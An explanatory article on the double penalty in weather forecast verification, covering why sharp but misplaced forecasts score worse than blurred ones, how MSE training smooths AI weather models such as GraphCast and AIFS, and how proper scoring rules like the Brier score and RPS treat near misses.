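# The double penalty in forecast scoring: specific predictions, near misses and AI forecasters

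## What is the double penalty?

The double penalty is an effect in forecast scoring in which a prediction that is right in substance but slightly wrong in place or time counts as two errors, where a vaguer prediction would count as one. Suppose a weather model forecasts a storm, and a storm of the predicted strength arrives one map cell away. A score that compares forecast and outcome cell by cell counts a miss where the storm happened and a false alarm where it was forecast. A forecast of no storm anywhere would have scored better because it would have incurred only the miss.

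Meteorologists encountered the effect as their models became detailed enough to represent individual storms. Any forecaster who has to choose how specific to be may face the same trade-off, including language models that predict world events and analysts who write threat scenarios (step-by-step accounts of how some harm could happen).

Meteorologists call the comparison of a forecast with what happened *verification*. A *point forecast* gives a single value or map ("10 mm of rain here"), while a *probability forecast* gives a probability for each possible outcome ("a 70% chance of rain"). For yes/no events such as rain or fog, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site from a joint working group on verification research, distinguishes four results: a hit (the event was forecast and happened), a miss (it was not forecast but happened), a false alarm (it was forecast but did not happen)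 and a correct negative (it was not forecast and did not happen). For amounts, a standard score is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, or its square root, the RMSE. Lower values are better for both.

### Two cells of rain

Goeber and Wilson, who both worked at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, asked why more detailed and more realistic forecasts so often scored worse. Their paper, *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, reduces the problem to two neighboring areas.

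Rain of intensity 1 falls in the left area and none in the right, so the outcome is (1, 0). A detailed model forecasts the right intensity in the wrong area, (0, 1). It is wrong by 1 in both areas, so its MSE is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and its RMSE is also 1. A forecast of no rain anywhere, (0, 0), is wrong by 1 on the left and correct on the right, so its MSE is 0.5 and its RMSE is about 0.71. A model too coarse to separate the two areas has to forecast the same amount *k* in both, and its MSE is [(1 − *k*)² + *k*²]/2. This is smallest at *k* = ½, where the RMSE is 0.5, half that of the detailed forecast.

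The one half in the flat forecast is an amount of rain, not a 50% probability. It means drizzle over both areas, and neither area gets drizzle. RMSE still ranks the flat forecast first, even though it has no variation across the map and the detailed forecast has the correct intensity and amount of variation.

How large the penalty is depends on the score. In absolute error it is exactly double: the displaced forecast is off by a total of 2, and every flat forecast between 0 and 1 is off by a total of 1. In squared error the displaced forecast does twice as badly as no rain and four times as badly as the best flat forecast. Lledó, Haiden and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, illustrate the effect with absolute error, and remark that human judgment would rank the two the other way round, especially when the displacement is small.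 (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.)

Most real misplacements are partial. If the forecast rain area overlaps the observed one by a fraction *f* of its width, the forecast misses a share 1 − *f* of the real rain and raises a false alarm over an equal area next to it. The MSE is then 1 − *f* and the RMSE is √(1 − *f*). The forecast beats the best flat forecast only if its RMSE is below 0.5, which requires *f* to exceed 3/4. It beats a forecast of no rain if *f* exceeds 1/2. A model that places a rain band with 60% overlap therefore scores better than one that forecast no rain, but worse than one that forecast half the rain intensity over twice the area. Goeber and Wilson add that narrow features, such as rain bands and squall lines, are penalized most, because a position error as large as the feature itself brings the full penalty.

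Once the forecast storm no longer overlaps the observed one, the RMSE is the same whether the forecast is off by 50 km or 500 km. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* (Lledó, Skok and Haiden, 2024) treats this as a separate fault of cell-by-cell scores, since a modeling team may halve its location errors and see no change in its score.

### Nine cells, yes or no

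Squared error is not to blame for all of this, because yes/no scores show a similar effect. Goeber and Wilson's other example is a grid of nine cells in which heavy rain falls in one. One forecast puts the same heavy rain in a wrong cell. Another spreads the same total thinly over four cells, one of them the right one. The score they use is the equitable threat score (ETS), which counts hits as a share of all the cells where rain was forecast or fell, after a correction for lucky hits:

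ETS = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

Chance hits are the number of cells with observed rain times the number with forecast rain, divided by the total number of cells. A perfect forecast has an ETS of 1, and 0 indicates no skill.

For the displaced forecast, chance hits are 1 × 1/9, or 0.11, and the ETS is (0 − 0.11)/(2 − 0.11) = −0.06. For the smeared forecast, chance hits are 1 × 4/9, or 0.44, and the ETS is (1 − 0.44)/(4 − 0.44) = 0.16, so the smeared forecast scores higher. The comparison changes when the threshold for "rain" rises from 1 mm to 4 mm, so that only heavy rain counts.

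| | Displaced rain (either threshold) | Smeared rain, 1 mm threshold | Smeared rain, 4 mm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct negatives | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Frequency bias | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| ETS | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0 |

Frequency bias is the number of cells with forecast rain divided by the number with observed rain, and is ideally 1. The smeared forecast has light rain in four times as many cells as it should and heavy rain in none. At the 4 mm threshold, its entries are the same as those of a forecast of no rain, but its ETS of 0 is still higher than the displaced forecast's −0.06.

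Other scores would rank the three forecasts differently. Ranked by the share of cells correct at the 1 mm threshold, the forecast of no rain comes first with eight of nine, followed by the displaced forecast with seven and the smeared forecast with six. Goeber and Wilson conclude that one should use at least two independent measures, because a yes/no table can still vary in two ways when the observations are fixed.

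### Which forecast is better?

Their answer is "It depends." A model developer would probably prefer the displaced forecast, because its distribution of light and heavy rain is perfect, which suggests the model's physics is sound. Widespread drizzle can be a symptom of faults such as too much cloud or weak ascent over too large an area, and it can cause new ones, such as wet soil where it should be dry. A model that produced heavy rain in the wrong cell today may produce it in the right cell next time, whereas one that always spreads rain thinly may miss every heavy event.

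Which forecast is better for a customer depends on how much each kind of error harms them. For light rain, a customer who loses a great deal from a missed event is better off with the smeared forecast, since it caught the event. A customer harmed more by false alarms is better off with the displaced forecast, which raised one false alarm against the smeared forecast's three. For heavy rain, that second customer is better off with the smeared forecast because it raises no alarm at all, though a forecast that never mentions heavy rain would have the same advantage.

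JWGFVR distinguishes between the *quality* of a forecast, which is how well it matches what happened, and its *value*, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. In its example of value without quality, which is a case of double penalty, a model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region and thunderstorms do develop there, but none of them is in the predicted spot. The forecast gets poor standard scores but could be very useful to someone writing the public forecast for the region. Its example of quality without value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

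Some users need a forecast to match exactly. *Spatial and Object-Oriented Verification* (Brown and Ebert, 2004) lists flash floods, hurricane landfall and space shuttle launches among such cases. A flood forecast that puts the rain in the next river valley warns the wrong town. For these users, the miss and the false alarm are both real errors, and a score should count both. The double penalty distorts the assessment of a forecast for users who could have made use of a near miss.

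### Where the idea came from

Later writers credit the double penalty to three different sources, each of which contributed something different. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) cites 1995 work by Ross Hoffman and others. *Novel measures for summarizing high-resolution forecast performance* (Gilleland, 2021) cites a 2002 paper by Clifford Mass and others. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces the effect to a 2008 paper by Elizabeth Ebert.

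Hoffman et al. (1995), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*, divide the error of a forecast map into three parts. Displacement error is the part one can remove by sliding the forecast until it best fits the real weather, and amplitude error is the part one can then remove by strengthening or weakening it. The rest is residual error. In a 48-hour forecast of pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere, displacement and amplitude together made up most of the error, and displacement was the larger of the two. Atmospheric and Environmental Research's *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis* (1998), the final report to NASA on a follow-up project, explains the motive, which was to find objective measures of skill that agree better with people's subjective ones. Unlike the two-cell example, real forecasts seldom contain displacement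 error alone. In one of the report's cases, the great East Coast storm of March 1993, the 60-hour forecast put the storm's center too far to the west-northwest and also made it about 30 hPa too weak.

Mass and his group at the University of Washington provided the evidence that finer models did not always score better. *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?* (Mass, Ovens and colleagues, 2001) presented the results a year before the journal paper. The group had run the same weather model in real time with grid points 36, 12 and 4 km apart and compared its forecasts with observations across western Washington State. Going from 36 to 12 km improved the forecasts of rain, temperature and wind. Going from 12 to 4 km improved temperature and wind forecasts only slightly, and rain scores generally got worse. Forecasts of sea-level pressure improved little at either step.

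The double penalty does not explain all of that. Mass and colleagues link the decline in rain scores to overprediction. The 4 km model produced too much rain on the windward slopes and crests of the mountains, a real fault that a good score should register. For heavy rain on the windward slopes, the 4 km grid even appeared more accurate. The clearer sign of a double penalty in their work is a single case study, in which the finest grid gave more realistic structures but the scores did not reflect this. Brown and Ebert reproduced three pressure maps from the 2002 paper, with RMS errors of 4.19, 4.81 and 5.25 millibars, to illustrate that realistic detail produces larger errors when its position or timing is wrong.

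The name was in use by September 2004, when Brown and Ebert included a slide headed "Double penalty" in their presentation at a workshop in Montreal. The slide compares two forecasts of the same volume of rain. The sharp, misplaced one has an RMS error of about 4.7, and the smooth one about 2.7. The effect was already well known before Ebert's 2008 paper, which contributed to the remedy. *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* (Ebert, 2009) explains that several groups had devised scores that give credit for closeness, including the Fractions Skill Score, and that the 2008 paper showed how to compute them all in the same way, by sliding a window of adjustable size across the map.

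### Finer grids and late storms

A model with cells 100 km wide cannot represent a single thunderstorm, so it cannot misplace one. A finer grid adds smaller features and, as Subich and colleagues note, more opportunities to misplace them. Smaller features also have to be placed more precisely. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather models, treats a weather feature as a wave of height *A*. Written in terms of the wavelength *L*, its formula for the MSE of a forecast that displaces the wave by a distance *d* is *A*²[1 − cos(2π*d*/*L*)]. A forecast that omits the wave has an MSE of *A*²/2, so displacing the wave scores worse than omitting it once *d* exceeds one-sixth of the wavelength. That threshold is 500 km for a weather system with a wavelength of 3,000 km and 5 km for a rain band with a wavelength of 30 km.

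Small features are also harder to place. Roberts and Lean point out in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (2008) that errors grow fastest at small scales, and that a model with a grid near 1 km may look more realistic without being more accurate. By early 2023, ECMWF was producing experimental global forecasts on a 4.5 km grid, compared with 9 km for its operational forecasts. Lledó and colleagues wrote that ECMWF needed new scores because of the double penalty.

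Ebert's example from Brisbane shows that a useful forecast can score poorly. In November 2008 a model with a grid of about 5 km forecast a band of rain near the coast seven hours ahead. The rain fell slightly west of the forecast position. The ETS was 0.27 for any appreciable rain and 0.15 for heavy rain, which Ebert calls discouraging, given that a forecaster in Brisbane would have found the forecast exceedingly useful. Forecasters do not take such maps literally. They may know from experience that a model tends to place rain correctly to within 40 to 70 km and an hour or two, and they allow for that error. Ebert picked this case because it had already been judged a good forecast, so it does not show how often useful forecasts score poorly.

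The double penalty also affects weather models that learn from data. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) notes that a storm forecast 10 km from its true position counts as both a false alarm and a miss under exact matching. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) compares two versions of a machine-learning model and finds that the one with less local detail generally has a slightly lower cell-by-cell RMSE.

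The same holds for errors in time. If the two cells in Goeber and Wilson's example are two successive hours at one weather station, a downpour that comes an hour late produces the same numbers: an RMSE of 1 for the forecast with the right intensity, 0.71 for no rain and 0.5 for half the rain in both hours. On a map, a timing error is often also a position error, since a storm that moves at 50 km an hour and runs an hour late is 50 km out of place. In the case study in Mass's 2002 paper, a small timing error hid the merits of the 4 km forecast. *Verification of Temporal Variations in Mesoscale Numerical Wind Forecasts* tested the hypothesis that the detail of a finer grid becomes a "liability" under traditional scores. It used a year of wind forecasts over the mountains of southern New Mexico, on grids of 30 and 3.3 km, and a set of scores with increasing tolerance for wind changes that came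 early or late.

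## Why does squared error reward blurred forecasts?

The two-cell example involved a single storm forecast in the wrong place. Over a season, a weather model gets many features partly right, and a short calculation shows that it minimizes mean squared error by forecasting them more weakly than they occur.

### The best strength for an imperfect forecast

Take a quantity such as temperature, expressed as a departure from normal, and scale it so that its variance is 1. Let Y be the outcome and X the forecast, and suppose that both average zero. Two numbers then determine the score. The standard deviation of the forecast, σ, measures its strength: a forecast with σ = 1 varies as much as the real weather, and one with σ = 0 is flat and always predicts normal conditions. The correlation ρ measures how well the forecast's highs and lows line up with the real ones, whatever their strength. Subich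 and colleagues multiply out the squared difference:

MSE = E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

Here E means the expected value, or long-run average. The same expression can take a more revealing form:

MSE = (σ − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²)

Only a more skillful forecast, meaning one with a higher correlation ρ with the weather, can reduce the 1 − ρ² part of the error. The other part depends on σ, the forecast's variability relative to the weather's, and is zero when σ = ρ. A forecast with a correlation of 0.6 therefore gets its lowest MSE when it varies only 60% as much as the weather does.

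| MSE | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength (σ = 1) | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Damped (σ = ρ) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Flat (σ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At full strength, the MSE is 2 − 2ρ, which is higher than the flat forecast's MSE of 1 whenever ρ is below 0.5. A full-strength forecast with a correlation of 0.4 therefore has an MSE of 1.2, worse than the flat forecast's, even though the flat forecast contains no information about the weather and the full-strength one does.

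The correlation between a displaced feature and the real one falls to 0.5 when a rain band's overlap drops to three-quarters or a wave's shift reaches one-sixth of a wavelength, which are the thresholds given earlier.

Goeber and Wilson conclude that a forecaster judged on RMSE alone should cut the variability of the forecast by (1 − ρ) × 100%, where ρ is the correlation between forecast and observations. This helps little when the forecast is good. At ρ = 0.95, it lowers the MSE only from 0.10 to 0.0975. The incentive to blur grows as forecasts get worse, so in weather it is strongest for small features and long lead times.

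### The mean is not a picture of the weather

Squared error rewards blurred forecasts because the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose full-strength forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with observed temperatures, and tomorrow's forecast is 10 degrees above normal. On days with such a forecast, the temperature will average about 6 degrees above normal, so the single number with the smallest expected squared error is about 6 degrees above normal.

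Goeber and Wilson call the smoothing of a forecast to improve its RMSE "hedging". The word fits a forecaster who expects a sharp storm and issues a smooth map to score better, but not one who reports 6 degrees as an honest estimate of the average of what might happen. A map of averages becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a picture of tomorrow's weather.

An average may not be a possible outcome. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, and a map of averages shows calm conditions that nobody expects. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports a bias of this kind in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained to minimize MSE. Wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's forecasts of the two wind components were much too low.

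Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove in *Expectations vs. Realities* that if outcomes are partly unpredictable, no single-valued forecast can have both the lowest possible MSE and the right distribution of values. The variance of the outcomes is the variance of their predictable part plus the average variance that remains once the forecaster has used all the available information. The mean forecast, which has the lowest MSE, contains only the predictable part, so it varies too little. With ρ = 0.6, the mean forecast has a variance of 0.36, and the missing 0.64 is also its MSE.

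A better model does not remove the conflict, which grows as forecasts extend further ahead. In one of Green and colleagues' simulations of a noisy chaotic system, the unpredictable share of the variance rose from 5% at 20 steps ahead to 57% at 100 and 87% at 200.

However, forecasts can regain some of the lost realism with only a small increase in MSE. Green and colleagues found that, across nine real data sets, accepting an MSE up to 5% above the minimum brought the distribution of forecast values closer to that of the outcomes by a median of 17.3%. This is probably because MSE changes very little near its minimum, which follows from the formula for σ and ρ. At ρ = 0.6, a 5% increase in MSE, from 0.64 to 0.67, allows σ to rise from 0.60 to 0.78, which restores nearly half of the missing variability.

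Green and colleagues recommend that modelers first find the candidates with nearly the lowest MSE and then choose the most realistic among them. The order matters because their measure of realism depends only on the overall distribution of values. A forecast that repeated the weather of a random past day would score well on this measure but be useless.

### When the score becomes the training target

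In a physics-based model, equations of motion determine how strong a storm becomes, and the forecast is scored afterwards. A neural network has no such equations. Training adjusts its internal parameters, over many thousands of rounds, to reduce a *loss function*, which measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. If the loss is MSE, training pushes the network toward σ = ρ.

Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry observed this while training a coarse version of GraphCast. They tracked temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km and compared the strength of the predicted patterns with their correlation with the real ones. After a rapid adjustment from random starting values, the two numbers stayed close together. The network first smoothed these patterns away, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to forecasts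 of up to 72 hours, the smoothing increased with lead time, as the formula implies.

Some models smooth their forecasts more than others. *Learning to Advect* (2026) compares several AI weather models and finds that two of them, FuXi and Baguan, lose a substantial part of their variability for several weather variables after about day five. The paper warns that such models can get favorable RMSE values at long lead times while representing less of the real variability. A model can therefore rank well by RMSE partly because its forecasts are blurred. Subich and colleagues note that GraphCast's developers checked for this by comparing their model with competing forecasts that had also been blurred by the optimal amount.

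Blurring could easily harm forecasts of heavy rain. The pre-operational version of ECMWF's AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), predicted too much light rain and too little rain above 10 mm a day. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that smoothing and a coarser grid than that of ECMWF's physics-based model may explain the missing heavy rain. The excess light rain had at least one other cause, which was that the network could output negative rain. Making this impossible during training removed most of the excess.

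One remedy is to change the loss. *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) describes an early attempt, in which networks learned to predict thunderstorms over Taiwan an hour ahead using many losses that compare patterns over an area or at chosen scales. Losses that filtered the maps by scale gave much better calibrated probabilities than a pixel-by-pixel loss. The pixel-by-pixel networks still performed surprisingly well, so how much a conventional loss harms forecasts depends on the task.

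### Separating strength from placement

Subich and colleagues looked for a loss that would produce a single sharp forecast. They first split a global map into waves of different lengths, from thousands of kilometers down to the limit of the grid. Each wavelength has its own strength and its own correlation with the real weather, which they call coherence. In the notation used above, the MSE at one wavelength is

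MSE = (1 − σ)² + 2σ(1 − ρ)

The term (1 − σ)² is the amplitude error, which is zero when the waves have the right strength. The term 2σ(1 − ρ) is the phase error, which comes from waves that do not line up with the real ones. Because the phase error is proportional to σ, a network can reduce it by weakening the waves, without placing them more accurately.

The adjusted loss replaces σ in the phase term with the larger of σ² and 1, so making a wave weaker than the real one no longer reduces the penalty for misplacing it. At ρ = 0.6, the effect is as follows:

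| Forecast | Amplitude error | Phase error in MSE | MSE | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength (σ = 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Damped (σ = 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Almost flat (σ near 0) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The full-strength forecast has the same value in both columns, so the adjusted loss penalizes a displaced storm as much as before, even when it is a near miss. But a forecast that weakens the storm or leaves it out now scores worse than one that puts it in the wrong place.

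To test the loss, Subich and colleagues continued training a published version of GraphCast with quarter-degree grid spacing. They used ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, starting with six-hour forecasts and extending them in stages to 72 hours, and kept 2022 for evaluation. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a year. When they ran the same schedule with ordinary MSE and with mean absolute error, both versions still smoothed fine detail too much, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

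The main result is that *effective resolution*, the finest scale at which a model behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures are defined differently. For the original GraphCast, 1,250 km is the wavelength at which five-day forecasts have lost a quarter of the energy in the real patterns, a cutoff the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. The retrained model never loses detail in that way. Its long forecasts instead have too much energy in the smallest patterns, and 160 km is roughly where the excess begins. The gain is large, but part of the new detail at the finest scales is noise.

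The clearest practical benefit of retraining was in forecasts of tropical cyclones. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian, the most intense Atlantic hurricane of 2022, within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Over the summer of 2022, the original's cyclones were too weak, and increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, which are themselves a little weak. The two versions had equivalent position errors. Retraining also made strong surface winds over North America more realistic. Temperature extremes changed little, since they depend heavily on the height of the ground, which the model is given exactly.

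Rain forecasts benefited least. Their probability scores got worse at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones. Subich and colleagues attribute this to the split into waves, which suits quantities that vary smoothly around an average better than rain, which is often local and never negative.

The effect of sharpening on ordinary RMSE is harder to establish. For a fixed correlation of 0.6, moving from the damped forecast to full strength raises the RMSE from 0.80 to 0.89, so a single sharp forecast should have a higher RMSE unless it also places features more accurately. Subich and colleagues measured RMSE on the average of nine forecasts launched 12 hours apart, and found little change. Because that average is a blurred forecast, the result shows that the retrained model kept its underlying skill, but not how much sharpening raises the RMSE of a single forecast.

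The sharper, retrained model did not always get the best probability scores, either. At five days, its sets of nine forecasts scored about as well for temperature as those from the blurrier version trained on absolute error, and slightly worse for humidity and wind.

### Many sharp forecasts

The other remedy is to produce many forecasts of what might happen and leave the averaging to the user. Meteorologists call the set an *ensemble* and each forecast a *member*. Physics-based ensembles start from slightly different estimates of the current weather, and often add random changes to the model as well. The same method works poorly with AI models that produce blurred forecasts. Price and colleagues tried it with GraphCast and found that the members were too similar, which made the ensemble overconfident.

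GenCast generates varied forecasts directly, by starting each one from different random noise. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It refines the noise step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, then repeats the process from that state until it reaches day 15.

Price and colleagues illustrate the result with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts are sharp both one day and 15 days ahead, and their fine detail is nearly as strong as in the real weather. The average of 50 of them is blurry and looks much like GraphCast's single forecast. This is direct evidence that the blur in GraphCast comes from averaging over possible futures, and that a neural network can produce fine detail when trained to.

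A realistic ensemble member has a poor MSE on its own because its random details don't match the ones that occur. Suppose the mean forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and hence an MSE of 0.64. The outcome differs from the mean forecast by an unpredictable amount with a variance of 0.64. A perfect ensemble member differs from the mean forecast by a separate random amount with the same variance, so its MSE is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, which is worse than that of a flat forecast.

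Users who want a low RMSE can average the ensemble's members. GenCast's ensemble average had an RMSE as low as or lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time that Price and colleagues tested. On the CRPS, a score for probability forecasts of a quantity, GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of them. Unlike a single map, an ensemble can supply both the mean and realistic pictures of what might happen.

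ECMWF pursued the same goal more directly. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, kept most of the design of AIFS but added random noise as an input and replaced MSE with a loss based on the CRPS. During training, the model makes two or four forecasts from the same starting point. The loss rewards these forecasts for being close to the outcome and for differing from one another, so identical blurred forecasts are no longer the best solution. In ten-day forecasts, the MSE-trained AIFS visibly lost small-scale detail, but the members of AIFS-CRPS did not. For most quantities above the surface, the new ensemble scored 5 to 20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

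Early versions of AIFS-CRPS, like the retrained GraphCast, had too much fine detail. Contour lines that should have been smooth became wiggly at long lead times, until Lang and colleagues filtered out small features carried over from the previous step. ECMWF later developed a loss that scores broad and fine patterns separately. In tests reported in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), this loss controlled small-scale variability better without reducing skill. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compared twelve versions of the loss and found that every explicit treatment of scale made the patterns more realistic.

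### Operational models in late 2026

Sharp AI ensembles are now part of routine forecasting. ECMWF's AIFS ENS went into operation on July 1, 2025, and produces 51 forecasts at a time alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). An upgrade on May 12, 2026 introduced the loss that separates scales. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), announced on December 4, extends the same approach to experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Google's more recent FGN model also uses CRPS training, as Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield note.

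*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports the weather company HurriLab's analysis of forecasts for Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida panhandle in October 2026. Google DeepMind's ensembles ranked first for the storm's track, followed by the AI ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service. Both agencies' physics-based ensembles were far behind and forecast landfall at least 24 hours too late. This is only one storm, and the ranking is better evidence of skill than of sharpness, since the blurred and sharpened versions of GraphCast placed cyclones equally well in Subich and colleagues' tests.

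Single blurred forecasts are still in use. ECMWF has run AIFS Single, which produces one forecast at a time, since February 2025, and trained its first operational versions on MSE. Moldovan and colleagues acknowledge the smoothing but say that MSE training takes less compute, which makes it attractive for testing new features. They add that models trained this way still make useful predictions of extreme events.

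The May 2026 upgrade made AIFS Single's forecasts somewhat less smooth and corrected the strength of the Hadley circulation, the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that these gains in realism did not lead directly to better verification scores.

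## Does scoring probabilities instead of single predictions remove the problem?

A forecaster who has to issue a single map must choose between a sharp storm that may be in the wrong place and a blurred one that nobody expects to see. Forecasters can avoid this choice by giving probabilities. In the two-cell example, a forecaster who is sure of rain of intensity 1 but doesn't know which area it will hit can give each area a 50% chance of full-strength rain. This honestly reports what the forecaster knows, unlike the flat forecast of drizzle in both areas.

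Whether probability scoring treats near misses fairly depends on the score. Some scores reward exaggeration, and only some of those that reward honesty also give credit for being close.

### Why honesty gets the best expected score

The Brier score for a yes/no event is (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the true probability is *p*. The score is then (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is

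*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. If the true probability is 70%, an honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 50% has 0.25, and a report of 100% has 0.30. A score is *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

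This is the same squared error that led forecasters to weaken their storms to σ = ρ. In both cases, the forecast that scores best on average is the mean of the possible outcomes. For a yes/no outcome, that mean is the probability of a yes, so here forecasters score best by reporting the true probability.

The Brier score does not reward vagueness for its own sake, either. Suppose an event happens on half of all days. A forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25. One who can tell which days have a 90% chance and which have a 10% chance, and forecasts those probabilities, averages a better score of 0.09. More extreme probabilities improve the score when the forecaster knows enough to justify them.

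Not every plausible score has this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and *o*, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, give an example from seasonal forecasting in Australia, where forecasters state the chances that a season will fall in the lowest, middle or highest third of past values. In 2005 Fawcett and others scored such forecasts using a method that gives four times as many points for a correct outer third as for a correct middle third. Under this method, a forecaster who believes the chances are 5%, 65% and 30% gets the best expected score by giving the highest third 100%.

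Even a proper score can be too forgiving if it is not strictly proper. The *diagonal score*, which Taggart and Loveday analyze, is sensitive only to whether a forecast is above or below the normal value at each probability level. Suppose daily maximum temperatures average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and the forecaster expects 28 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. Reporting a standard deviation of 1, 2, 6 or 9 would have the same expected score as reporting 4.

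### What counts as hedging

Under the older meteorological definition, forecasters hedge when they issue a forecast that differs from their own judgment. Taggart and Loveday trace this definition to papers by Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and by Murphy in 1978, and Goeber and Wilson's use of "hedging" for smoothed maps fits it. This kind of hedging happens before the event, and a strictly proper score removes the incentive for it.

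In everyday speech, "hedging" often means expressing uncertainty, as when someone says there is a 60% chance of rain. In the older sense, this is not hedging if the speaker believes 60%. Strictly speaking, a forecaster who believes 60% but announces "rain" has hedged in that sense, because the announcement expresses a certainty the forecaster does not have.

Some meteorologists use "hedging" to mean relabeling forecasts after the event. They look back over a season and ask whether changing some forecasts, say from "dry" to "light rain", would have improved the average score. SEEPS, a widely used score for rain forecasts in three categories (dry, light and heavy), resists such relabeling, which improves the score only if the original category occurred less often when it was forecast than it does in general.

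Taggart and Loveday show that such resistance is a poor guide to what a score encourages beforehand. They imagine a weather system that brings the same chances of rain to nine places: 65% for any rain, 23% for more than 5 mm and 2.5% for more than 10 mm. Each place needs a single forecast in millimeters. To get the best expected SEEPS score, the forecaster should predict more than about 6 mm in the drier climates and less than 0.2 mm in the wettest, although the expected rainfall is 2.9 mm everywhere.

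Forecasters need to be told what to report, such as the mean or the median, before any of those single numbers can count as the honest one. A score is called *consistent* with that instruction if following it gives the forecaster the best expected score. Taggart and Loveday recommend that meteorologists speak of proper and consistent scores and avoid the word "hedging".

### Why a confident near miss scores badly

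A single map, read as a probability forecast, gives one cell a 100% chance of rain and the next cell 0%. If the rain falls in the next cell, the Brier score is 1 in both cells, so the double penalty remains. However, the forecaster could have given each cell a 50% chance, which would have scored 0.25 in both.

Suppose a storm is sure to hit one of three neighboring cells and the forecaster has no idea which. Adding up the Brier scores of the three cells gives these expected totals:

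| Forecast | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Certain of the middle cell | 1.33 |
| No storm in any cell | 1.00 |
| One-third chance in each cell | 0.67 |

The confident forecast still does worse than no storm, as in the original problem, but the honest forecast does better than both. With *N* equally likely cells, its total is 1 − 1/*N*, which is always below the 1.00 for no storm. The advantage shrinks as the location becomes more uncertain, and with 100 cells the honest forecast scores 0.99.

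When forecasters can give probabilities, a confident near miss scores poorly because the forecaster was overconfident. Overconfidence is a real fault, since anyone who relied on the stated 100% would have made bad decisions. The original complaint still applies to a forecaster who has to give one map, one date or one story without probabilities.

### Missing by a month

A scoring rule can be proper whether or not it gives a near miss more credit than a wild one. Suppose an event happens once in a year, in August. The multi-category Brier score adds the squared errors for all twelve months. A forecaster who was certain of July has an error of 1 for July and 1 for August, for a total score of 2. A forecaster who was certain of January also scores 2.

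The *ranked probability score* (RPS) uses running totals instead. Let *F*ₖ be the probability that the event will have happened by the end of month *k*, and let *O*ₖ be 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it has not. The score is the sum of the squared differences:

RPS = (*F*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*F*₂ − *O*₂)² + … + (*F*₁₂ − *O*₁₂)²

The forecaster who was certain of July has the wrong running total only at the end of July, when they expected the event to have happened and it had not, so their RPS is 1. A forecaster who was certain of January has the wrong total at the end of every month from January to July and scores 7. If a forecast names one month with certainty, its RPS is the number of months by which it is off.

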